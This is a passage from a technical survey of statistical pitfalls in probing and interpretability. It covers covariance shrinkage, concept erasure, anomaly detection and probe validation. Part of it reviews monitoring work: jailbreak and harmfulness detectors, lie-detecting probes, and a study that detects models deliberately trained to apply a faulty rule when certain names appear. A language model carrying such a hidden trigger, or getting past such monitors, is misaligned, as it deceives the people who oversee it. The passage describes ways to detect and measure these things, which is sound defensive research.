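None of these methods rotates the eigenvectors, so PCA on a shrunk covariance returns the same components. In the example with a true variance of 5, replacing the estimate of 6.25 with 4 lowers the squared error due to this direction from about 12 to 7. No other value lowers it further, because the remaining error comes from the 30-degree angle between the estimated and true directions. Shrinkage does change directions that a method computes using the inverse of the covariance, such as the weights of some classifiers.

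### Ridge penalties

Many researchers shrink covariances without calling it that. Adding a constant κ to every eigenvalue before inverting, known as a ridge penalty, gives

S + κI = (1 + κ/m) [(1 − w) S + w m I], with w = κ / (κ + m)

A ridge is thus linear shrinkage followed by a change of scale, which does not affect the direction of a classifier or the ranking of distances. The best weight of 2/3 in the first example corresponds to κ = 2. Ridge regression inverts the same matrix, so a linear probe trained with squared error and a ridge penalty also uses a shrunk covariance.

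The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of the activations. With κ = 0.01, the weight on the identity is 1% if the average variance is 1 and 91% if it is 0.001. The same setting can therefore do almost nothing in one layer and remove nearly all the covariance structure in another. The review *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes choosing the penalty by cross-validation, using the likelihood of held-out data. For a probe, held-out prediction error is a better criterion, because the best weight for predicting a label can differ from the best weight for estimating a covariance.

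### Steep spectra and massive activations

Ledoit and Wolf's weight is small when the true eigenvalues vary a lot, because pulling the largest ones towards the average would cause large errors. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/j at width 4,096, scaled to average 1, a² is about 84. With 4,096 samples, b² is about 1, so the weight on the identity is only 1.2%. The smallest shrunk eigenvalue is then about 0.012, while the smallest true eigenvalue is 0.11. Whitening with this estimate would give new activations a variance of more than 9 in the corresponding direction, instead of 1. Nonlinear shrinkage would assign that direction a variance of at least 0.11, since the true variance is at least 0.11 in every direction.

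With 500 samples, the shrinkage weight rises to 9%. Shrinkage then assigns a variance of 0.09 to each direction in which the sample has none, but the true variance in those directions averages at least 0.27. The estimate is invertible, but its inverse still exaggerates these directions at least threefold on average. Linear shrinkage minimises absolute error in the covariance, whereas whitening needs small relative errors.

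A single massive activation is enough to make the method ineffective. Suppose one coordinate has variance 1,000 and the other 4,095 have variance 1. For the others alone, the best shrinkage weight is 1, because their population covariance is the identity. Including the large coordinate reduces the weight to about 0.007 at 4,096 samples, even if that coordinate is Gaussian, so the other eigenvalues keep nearly all of their spurious spread from 0 to 4.

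Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before shrinking solves the problem in this example. Leaving out the few tokens with massive activations is safer where possible, because they make the standard deviation hard to estimate. Neither step helps if the dominant direction is spread over many coordinates. In that case, a researcher can remove the leading components, shrink the rest and then add the leading components back.

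*Compression Hacking* (2025), a study of language-model representations, also warns that the identity target works badly when one eigenvalue dominates. Its alternative pulls all eigenvalues towards the largest one instead of the average, which preserves the largest but inflates the others. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 and the weight is 1/√n, which is 1/64 with 4,096 samples. The method then adds almost 16 to the estimated variance of directions whose true variance is 1.

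A better target than the identity is often available. *Multi-Target Shrinkage* (2014) combines several targets, each with its own weight, and reports improvements over standard shrinkage on two neuroscience datasets. For a narrow set of prompts, one natural target is the same layer's covariance over general text, which a researcher can estimate from millions of tokens. The researcher can shrink towards this target by whitening with it, shrinking towards the identity and then undoing the whitening. *Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise* (2018) uses the same three steps with the covariance of the noise. This procedure also changes the eigenvectors, which ordinary shrinkage cannot do.

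Park and colleagues do something close to this when they whiten with the whole vocabulary before shrinking the covariance within each concept. For their smallest concepts, γ is about 59. Under the Gaussian formula, the best weight on the identity exceeds 85% unless the variance of the true eigenvalues is more than ten times the square of their average. The shrunk estimate would contain little information about the concept's own covariance, so a plain average of the word vectors is the obvious control.

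### Repeated and correlated rows

The usual formula for the weight on the identity assumes independent rows. Suppose a dataset in the first example contains every activation ten times. S doesn't change, but the estimate of b² falls from 0.5 to 0.05 because the formula counts ten times as many samples. The weight then drops from 67% to 7%, and the actual error of the result rises from 0.17 to 0.44.

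Tokens from one document cause the same kind of error as exact copies would, so software that receives a million tokens may apply almost no shrinkage. Averaging within each document avoids this, as does choosing the shrinkage weight by cross-validation that holds out whole documents.

### Erasing a concept

Several interpretability methods depend on an inverse covariance, and an error in it affects each of them differently. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method for removing a concept from activations so that no linear classifier can recover it. This holds exactly when all classes have the same mean. Among the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest change on average. It whitens the activations, finds the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts that part. For a concept with two classes, the result is

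x − δ · [δᵀA⁻¹(x − x̄)] / [δᵀA⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference of means and A is the estimated covariance. The edit always moves activations along δ, and A only determines how far each one moves.

This edit makes the class means of the fitting data equal for any invertible A, so shrinking A doesn't weaken erasure on those data. As the weight on the identity goes to 1, LEACE approaches an ordinary projection that removes everything along δ.

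When the covariance estimate is poor, LEACE changes new activations more than necessary. For Gaussian data and an accurate δ, the average squared size of the edit is 1/(1 − γ) times the minimum, the same factor by which whitening inflates the variance of new data. When there are no more samples than dimensions, the activations in the fitting data usually determine their labels exactly. LEACE then just subtracts each fitting sample's class offset, but it predicts the offset poorly for new activations.

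The original experiments used 4,194,304 tokens to fit LEACE, which is plenty even for the widest model, LLaMA 30B, whose width is 6,656. Even if dependence between tokens reduced the effective sample a hundredfold, the edit would be only about 19% larger than necessary by this measure.

With millions of tokens, the covariance is useful. Using it to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an earlier method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. The earlier method also lacks an offset term, so the covariance may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that shrinking all the way to the identity would do harm with this much data.

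*Erasing concepts from neural representations with provable guarantees*, the PyPI page for an early release of the concept-erasure library from the research group EleutherAI, does not mention shrinkage. Its example fits an eraser on 2,048 samples of width 128, then trains a classifier on the same samples after erasure, and the classifier learns nothing. This check would succeed with any invertible covariance estimate. Users with few samples would benefit from checking which estimate their version computes and testing the eraser on held-out data.

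Shrinkage can't help if the concept has too many dimensions. In an example from *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), the concept is an entire second embedding that is only weakly related to the first. The cross-covariance matrix of the two is invertible, so exact LEACE maps every vector to zero. Sampling noise would have the same effect on two unrelated embeddings of equal width, because it makes the estimated matrix invertible. Changing A would make no difference, so the constraint has to be relaxed. The paper uses a regularised variant for learned embeddings.

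### Detecting unusual activations

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an activation is, relative to the covariance of a reference set:

D(x) = √((x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄))

With 5,120 Gaussian samples at width 4,096, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 4,096 on the reference set but 20,480 on new activations from the same population. A detector that sets its threshold from the reference distances would therefore flag almost all normal inputs. When there are no more samples than dimensions and the covariance is inverted with a pseudo-inverse, all reference samples generally have exactly the same distance.

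*TrajGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), selects layers using a threshold set at the 90th percentile of the distances in its malicious reference set. It runs PCA first and shrinks the covariance, and both steps reduce the gap between the distances of activations used in the fit and those of new ones. Setting the threshold from distances in a separate reference set would remove its bias. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) shrinks a covariance for a related reason, to keep nearly singular directions from inflating its score for the separation between two classes.

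*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) offers PCA as an option for stabilising the distance, keeping enough components to explain at least 95% of the variance. The number kept depends heavily on the spectrum. With true eigenvalues proportional to 1/j at width 4,096, the rule would keep about 2,600 directions, too many for a small sample. If a massive activation accounts for more than 95% of the variance, it would keep one direction and discard the rest.

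Measuring fewer variables can also avoid the problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trains a probe on each layer and computes Mahalanobis distances between the lists of probe outputs, so d is the number of layers instead of the width. The detector can then only detect anomalies that affect the probe outputs.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used full activations to detect when a model was applying a faulty rule. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use the faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned from easy questions with the first kind of name, then had to recognise the faulty rule on harder questions. The best detector on Mistral whitened new activations with the covariance of the trusted activations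 from the easy questions, then looked for directions of excess variance. It ranked a faulty case above a normal one 94% of the time on Mistral but only 79% on Llama. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

Because the datasets were small relative to the width, Johnston and colleagues restricted one of their detectors to the directions in which the trusted activations varied. This makes the covariance invertible, but it leaves the smallest nonzero eigenvalues uncorrected, and the detector cannot detect any anomaly outside those directions. Shrinkage would give the excluded directions a nonzero variance, so the detector could use them.

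However, better covariance estimates might not have changed the overall results. The Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour detector, which needs no covariance estimate. Both detectors did well on the same tasks, and performance closely followed how well a linear boundary could separate the two kinds of behaviour.

### The measured gain

No published work appears to compare LEACE or these anomaly detectors with and without shrinkage. The closest controlled test is in Mohammad and Bayazıt's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026). In each layer, they find a direction by multiplying the difference between the mean activations of harmful and safe prompts by an inverse covariance. A small classifier then uses a new prompt's projections onto these directions. In one test they varied only the covariance estimate, and in another only the method for finding the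 direction. The results below are F1 scores, which fall with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

| Direction | Llama 3.1 8B, full training set | With 100 training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Variances only, no correlations | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Ridge of 0.01 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 86.3 | 79.6 |
| Difference of means, no covariance | 85.8 | not reported |
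| Random direction | 77.2 | not reported |

Shrinkage scored 25 points higher than the raw inverse but only 0.5 points higher than the difference of means, which doesn't use a covariance estimate. The margins were similar on Mistral and OLMo2.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain why the raw inverse did worse than a random direction on the full training set. That set has more than 10,000 prompts for a width of 4,096, so an inverse estimated from that many independent Gaussian samples should have retained much of the signal. Directions that hardly vary at the last token, near-duplicate prompts and numerical error are more likely causes. Shrinkage protects against these too, so the 25 points do not measure its effect on sampling noise alone.

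Mohammad and Bayazıt write that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage has a particular advantage when data are scarce, but their fixed ridge scored 2.1 points higher with 100 samples. The ridge's better score is plausible because Ledoit and Wolf's weight minimises error in the covariance, while the classifier depends on an accurate inverse. The result comes from one small comparison and may depend on which 100 prompts they drew. A researcher with so few labels would do well to start with the difference of means and add a covariance only if it improves results on held-out prompts.

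## When can a linear probe find something that is not there?

Like PCA, a linear probe always returns a direction. If there are few enough training examples, then however they are labeled, even by coin toss, some direction separates the two classes perfectly. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many examples it takes before this stops being true.

### How many labels a probe can memorise

Cover's theorem concerns n points in N dimensions and a hyperplane through the origin. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Let C(n, N) be the number of labellings, out of 2ⁿ, that such a hyperplane can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this number by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either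 side, so one old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a point removes one dimension, so C(n, N − 1) of the old labellings give two, and

C(n + 1, N) = C(n, N) + C(n, N − 1)

A probe with an offset is equivalent to a hyperplane through the origin in d + 1 dimensions. With N = d + 1, the fraction of labellings that it can separate is

C(n, d + 1) / 2ⁿ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × ∑ₖ (n − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d

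This equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. The probability is 1 for up to d + 1 examples and one half at 2(d + 1) examples.

For d = 4,096, a probe can therefore fit every labelling of 4,097 examples and half of all labellings of 8,194. The fraction it can fit falls sharply around that point, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400. Perfect training accuracy is thus no evidence that the activations encode the label at 4,097 examples, and almost none at 8,194.

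These two thresholds depend on the number of dimensions. Keeping 50 principal components lowers them to 51 and 102 examples, while concatenating 32 layers of width 4,096 raises them to 131,073 and 262,146. A steep spectrum doesn't change them, because stretching the activations along some directions leaves separable data separable.

When a hyperplane separates the training data, logistic regression has no finite solution, since doubling the weights always lowers the loss. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extend Cover's result to labels that depend on the activations. For large Gaussian datasets they prove that a finite solution almost always exists if γ = d/n is below a threshold h, and almost never exists above it:

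h = min E[max(0, t₀Y + t₁V − Z)²]

The minimum is over the numbers t₀ and t₁. Y is the label (+1 or −1), V is Y times the activation's standardised projection onto the true direction, and Z is independent Gaussian noise.

If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the activations, h is 1/2, as in Cover's theorem. Anything that makes the labels easier to predict lowers h. With 90% of the examples in one class, h is 0.255 even without any signal, so a probe of width 4,096 needs about 16,000 examples instead of 8,200. In simulations with 4,000 examples at this imbalance, Candès and Sur always found a finite solution when γ was below 0.24 and never found one when γ was above 0.28.

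As the signal grows, h falls to zero. If a layer separates a concept perfectly, logistic regression has no finite solution at any sample size, so the lack of a finite solution is not evidence of noise. Most software hides this by adding a ridge penalty or stopping after a fixed number of steps, so the weights it returns depend on the size of the penalty or the number of steps.

### What held-out examples catch

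Memorising labels does not help a probe classify new examples, so testing on held-out data exposes memorisation. *To See or To Please* (2026) trains probes on the hidden states of three models that process both images and text, using random labels for 1,000 samples. It uses five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the data on a probe trained on the rest. The probes trained on random labels scored no higher than 0.53 at any layer of any model, where chance is 0.5. On the same hidden states, probes that told normal images from missing or noisy ones scored at least 0.99.

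A probe can also succeed with far fewer examples than dimensions. Suppose that the means of two equally common classes are a distance Δ apart and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. A difference-of-means probe trained on n balanced examples then classifies new ones correctly with a probability of about

Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. At width 4,096 and Δ = 6, this gives 67% with 10 examples, 88% with 80 and 99% with 590. A hyperplane could separate all three training sets under any labels, so only the held-out score distinguishes them. Even a high held-out score does not show that the weight vector points in the concept's true direction.

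The test set has to be large enough too. With m independent test examples and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/m). For 100 examples, that is 5 percentage points at chance and 4 points at 80% accuracy. If the 100 examples are split evenly across ten templates, and the probe's successes have a correlation of 0.3 within each template, they give the same precision as about 27 independent examples. The standard error at chance is then almost 10 points.

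### Leakage between training and test data

Held-out testing works only if the test examples are independent of the training examples. When both sets contain the same people, templates or passages, a probe can predict test labels by using features that identify those items and the labels learned for them in training.

Such overlap can be easy to miss. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes the output vectors of tokens in Pythia-160M, a small language model, for 35 categories. A vocabulary often contains several versions of a word, such as one with a capital letter and one with a leading space. Under a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training set. Keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841, which obscured one category's drop to exactly 0.5. That category's earlier accuracy had come entirely from variants.

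Neighbouring tokens cause the same problem. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether activations encode the probabilities of the hidden states behind a sequence, which change slowly from one position to the next. It reports that probes explained a median of 98.6% of the variance when training and test positions were mixed at random, and 97.6% on separate sequences. But for Qwen3.5-9B on one of the slowest processes, the figure fell from 88% with random mixing to 74% on separate sequences, and to 64% when the test positions formed a contiguous block of the same sequence. In both stricter tests, accuracy declined as this process became slower, a trend that the random split had hidden.

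Leakage can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. If one prompt is in the training set and its partner is in the test set, the probe tends to give the partner the wrong label. At one layer, the paper found an accuracy of 0.244 with random splits and 0.56 when both prompts in a pair were kept on the same side of the split. A researcher who used the random split to choose a layer would have rejected this one because of leakage.

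The remedy for leakage between training and test data is a grouped split, which puts all examples that share an entity, template, document or pair on the same side. Sometimes this makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) grouped all variants of each problem and found that the AUROC of its error-detecting probes changed by at most 0.003 in five models. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. Those probes were almost perfect under either split, so leakage could not have raised their scores much. A grouped split is a sensible default because it takes no extra work.

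### Labels that track something else

Grouping cannot help when the labels correlate with some other property throughout the dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes such a case in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One sparse-autoencoder feature separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts ended in a full stop more often, the human texts ended in a space more often, and the probes read the activation at the last token. A new test set from the same source would have confirmed the result because it would have contained the same difference in punctuation.

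Testing on data from a different source can expose these shortcuts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trains probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. The probes' agreement with the actual grades averaged 0.587 on texts from the collections used in training and 0.379 on texts from other collections, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the drop to the probes learning a text's language and topic as well as its quality.

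*Latent Undertow* (2026) compares ordinary cross-validation with a test that leaves out one whole dataset at a time. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.01 across ordinary folds, but 0.25 to 0.30 across left-out datasets. Small samples alone don't explain the larger spread, since even the smallest dataset, with 25 samples, would have a standard error of at most 0.10. Ordinary cross-validation therefore gave a precise estimate of how well the probes worked on a familiar mixture of datasets, but little information about how well they would work on new data.

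A low score on an out-of-distribution test can mean that the probe learned a shortcut, or that the model represents the property differently in the new setting. A more informative test uses data in which the suspected shortcut predicts the wrong label. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with answers for which truth was negatively correlated with both likelihood and compliance, and some lie detectors that had previously done well scored below chance. A probe that had only failed to transfer would be more likely to score near chance (0.5).

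### Choosing the best layer

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer represents a property best, so they often train a probe on every layer and report the highest score. Suppose that a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any signal, and that the test set has 100 examples. Each layer's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard error of 5 points. The largest of 32 independent Gaussian values lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer is expected to score

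50% + 2.07 × 5% ≈ 60%

For a single layer chosen beforehand, the probability of scoring 60% or more by chance is 2.8%, which many researchers would call significant. The probability that at least one of the 32 layers scores this high by chance is about 60%.

The layers of a real network are not independent, because each adds its output to a shared residual stream. If the scores of every pair of layers have correlation r, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.8, the best layer would score about 55% instead of 60%. With a larger test set of 10,000 examples, the best score would be about 51% even if the layers were independent.

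Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in networks trained on recordings of brain activity. In 36 comparisons, choosing the layer by its test score raised the reported peak by an average of 0.034, and by up to 0.191, compared with choosing it on separate validation data. In nine of the 36, it reversed the conclusion about whether an inner layer was better than the output layer. These figures somewhat overstate the inflation because the difference can never be negative and includes any real loss when noisy validation data lead to a worse layer.

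In language models, choosing the best-scoring layer sometimes inflates its score only slightly. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) scored its chosen layers again on a separate test split. The scores changed by 4.3% on average and by 14.1% at most, and they fell for nine of 12 models, as expected if selection had inflated the original scores. The scores of each model's top three layers differed by less than 0.015, so the choice among them made little difference.

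*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares ordinary cross-validation with a stricter form. The ordinary version used a fixed number of dimensions instead of picking the best one on the test folds, so the comparison gives little evidence about how much such picking would inflate a score. The paper nevertheless concludes that selection did not inflate its results at all, because the stricter form changed the AUROC by only 0.005 in one model and 0.026, in the opposite direction, in another.

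In the stricter form, nested cross-validation, an outer loop sets aside, say, a fifth of the groups. An inner loop splits the remaining groups to choose the layer, the penalty and any other setting. The researcher then retrains the probe with those settings on all the remaining groups, scores it once on the held-out fifth, and repeats the procedure for the other fifths. With five outer folds, four inner folds, 32 layers and five penalties, this takes 3,200 fits plus five final ones. That is practical for linear probes because the network has to compute the activations only once.

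The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, which may differ between folds. It does not measure how well any particular probe works. That requires a test set that the researcher has not used to make any choice. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* similarly used one dataset to pick the best of 80 layers for each of six training sets, then tested the six winners further.

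Nested validation matters most for small datasets. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites experiments in which the inflation in estimated performance grew with the number of settings tried and was most severe with a few hundred samples or fewer. Nested validation removed the inflation but made the estimates noisier. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that nesting cannot fix wrong labels, unrepresentative data or an outer split that leaks.

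If a full nested analysis is impractical, researchers can limit their claims. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) did not fully separate layer selection from its test data, so it presents its probe scores as evidence that the activations contain detailed information about emotions, not as an unbiased estimate for the best layer.

### Control tasks and description length

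A probe that labels nouns and verbs correctly might read grammar from the activations, or it might identify each word and output its usual label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to measure how well a probe can learn labels word by word. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

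Testing on held-out sentences does not rule out this kind of memorisation, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the training set had 39,832 sentences.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
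| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise far more. The layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to each word's identity.

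Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels, the total length is

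t₁ log₂ K − ∑ᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next one. The code is short only if the probe learns from few examples, so its length summarises the whole learning curve.

On ELMo's first layer, a neural-network probe was 97.5% accurate on real labels and 91.9% accurate on random ones, but the code for the real labels took 96 kilobits and the code for the random ones took 515. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the code for the real labels was still much shorter, at 173 kilobits against 302. Voita and Titov also found that code length depended less on the size of the probe than accuracy did.

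Later work questioned what selectivity measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses the language model itself with a learned prompt. It scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Activations that make a word easy to identify also make any label attached to that word easy to learn.

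*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length, while *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks. The 2026 paper's probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that a control probe can use only position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither method compares the network with an untrained one, even though *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that probes can beat chance on untrained networks too.

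### Probes trained on few labels

A better representation of the activations might reduce the number of labeled examples a probe needs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea with sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks, using 2 to 1,024 training examples. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, has a width of 3,584, so a probe could fit any labels on even the largest training sets. The autoencoder probes used only the features whose averages differed most between the classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard methods on the ordinary activations.

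To avoid selection on test data, they chose the method with the best validation score for each task and reported its test score. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods did not improve the average test score at any sample size. With plentiful data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly, which can happen because noise in the validation scores is more likely to lead to a wrong choice when there are more methods to choose from.

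Autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

An apparent success for autoencoder probes depended on a weak baseline. Letting them use each feature's maximum over all tokens raised the share of tasks on which they outperformed ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

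How many labels a probe needs depends heavily on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models and tested them on 14 other datasets. For each learning curve, Checkervarty fitted

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A is the AUROC, L and U are its lower and upper limits, k sets the steepness, and m is the number of examples that gives half of the total gain. The results below are for Gemma 3 27B.

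| What the probe detects | Examples until the curve levels off | Median m | AUROC on other kinds of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 110–170 | 22 | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 110–350 in most cases | 22 | 0.86 |
| Replies that follow instructions | 350 or more | 164 | 0.80 |

Each concept covers several kinds of conversation. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, the probe needed only about 7 to 11 examples to reach half of its gain for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how well training on one kind carried over to another. For instruction following, the kinds included unjustified refusals and contradictions of a supplied document, and examples of one were a poor substitute for examples of the other. Adding more examples of a kind already in the training set would therefore do little to improve such a probe.

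These sample sizes do not include all the labels used. Checkervarty also used a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled examples, depending on the concept, to decide when to stop training each probe. A researcher with only 80 labels in total could not do this and might get worse results.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, set their probes' hyperparameters in advance instead. They studied a case that matters for monitoring, where examples of bad behaviour are rare but normal examples are plentiful. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using many negative examples rather than an equal number raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

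The variance of a difference of means helps explain why extra negatives have a limited effect. In each coordinate it is σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². Increasing the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about 0.2σ², the same as having ten of each. More negatives cannot lower it below 0.2σ², because the five positives alone contribute that much.

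Doubling the number of spam examples with emails generated by a language model raised the probes' AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real emails. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated emails.

These results do not fully support the title's claim of reliability. The averages cover only the five probes with the highest test scores, and the researchers kept only examples that the model answered correctly. On text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points.

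The researchers could measure this only because they had many more positive examples held out for testing. With only ten positives in the test set, an uninformative probe's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.09, even with a very large number of negatives.

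## How close is an estimated direction to the true one?

A probe with high held-out accuracy can separate two classes, but that accuracy is a poor guide to how close its weight vector is to the true direction. This matters because researchers often compare the vector with other directions, erase it from activations, or add it to activations to change a model's behaviour, and these uses depend on where the vector points.

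Let δ be the true difference between two class means and Δ its length, and suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction. A weight vector with a cosine of c with δ and a well-placed threshold classifies new examples correctly with probability

Φ(cΔ/2)

When Δ = 8, the true direction δ is 99.997% accurate, and a vector 60 degrees from it is still 97.7% accurate. Two vectors 60 degrees from δ on opposite sides are equally accurate, even though they are 120 degrees apart.

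### The error of a difference of means

The difference between two class averages is δ plus an error. If C is the covariance within each class, and the averages use n₁ and n₂ independent examples, the expected squared length of this error is

tr(C) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where tr(C), the trace, is the total variance. With unit noise at width 4,096 and 128 examples per class, this is 4,096/64 = 64, so the error is about 8 units long. If the true separation is also 8, signal and noise are equally long. They are nearly perpendicular, so the estimate has a cosine of 8/√(64 + 64) ≈ 0.71 with the truth. In general,

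cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + tr(C)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/Δ²)

A cosine of 0.9 between the estimated and true directions takes about 550 examples per class, and 0.99 takes about 6,300. With 128 per class, the estimated direction is still 45 degrees off even though accuracy is already 99.8%, so high accuracy doesn't mean the direction is close.

Noise also makes the estimate too long, about 11.3 units instead of 8. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as the number of examples grew, the measured difference between positive and negative examples shrank, while steering with it improved. The formula predicts this shrinkage because noise adds less length in larger samples. This effect of noise also helps explain why the study found that the size of the separation predicted steering success poorly.

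The error is larger along directions with more variance. If the j-th eigenvalue of C is proportional to 1/j and the eigenvalues average 1, the expected squared error is still 64, but 11% of it lies along the top eigenvector. Errors from two separate experiments then have a typical cosine of 0.14 instead of 0.016.

Unequal class sizes can also bias the threshold. Suppose a monitor has 10 positive examples and 1,750 negative ones, and Δ is again 8. The estimated direction has a cosine of 0.37 with the true direction but still ranks new examples well, with an AUROC of 0.98. However, a threshold halfway between the two class averages would miss almost every new positive, because the average of the 10 positives is about 20 units from its true position, which leaves new positives closer to the negative average. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant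 analysis*, derive a correction for this bias. Choosing the threshold on held-out examples also works.

### How many examples do real directions need?

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly difference-of-means vectors converge as the number of contrast pairs grows. For each of 36 datasets about behaviour and personality, Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat to compute a reference vector from 500 contrast pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets. With 100 pairs, most datasets reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference vector.

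This comparison is slightly too favourable, because the 500 reference pairs include the 100 in the subset. Let v be the total variance of the pair differences divided by the squared length of their true mean. The expected cosine between a vector from m of the pairs and the reference is about

√((1 + v/500) / (1 + v/m))

For pure noise, v is infinite and the cosine is √(100/500) ≈ 0.45, not zero. A measured cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies that v is about 31. The cosine with the population direction is then 0.87 for the vector from 100 pairs and about 0.94 for one from the 250 pairs that Braun used for steering. The correction is small, so sampling error is not a serious problem for most of these vectors.

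*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) found similar stability for directions that represent languages. It compared vectors estimated from 100 translated sentences with vectors estimated from 1,000, for 28 languages in six models. The cosine for each model's least stable language, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 across the models. The 1,000 sentences again include the 100, which raises the cosine, but pure noise with the same overlap would give only 0.32.

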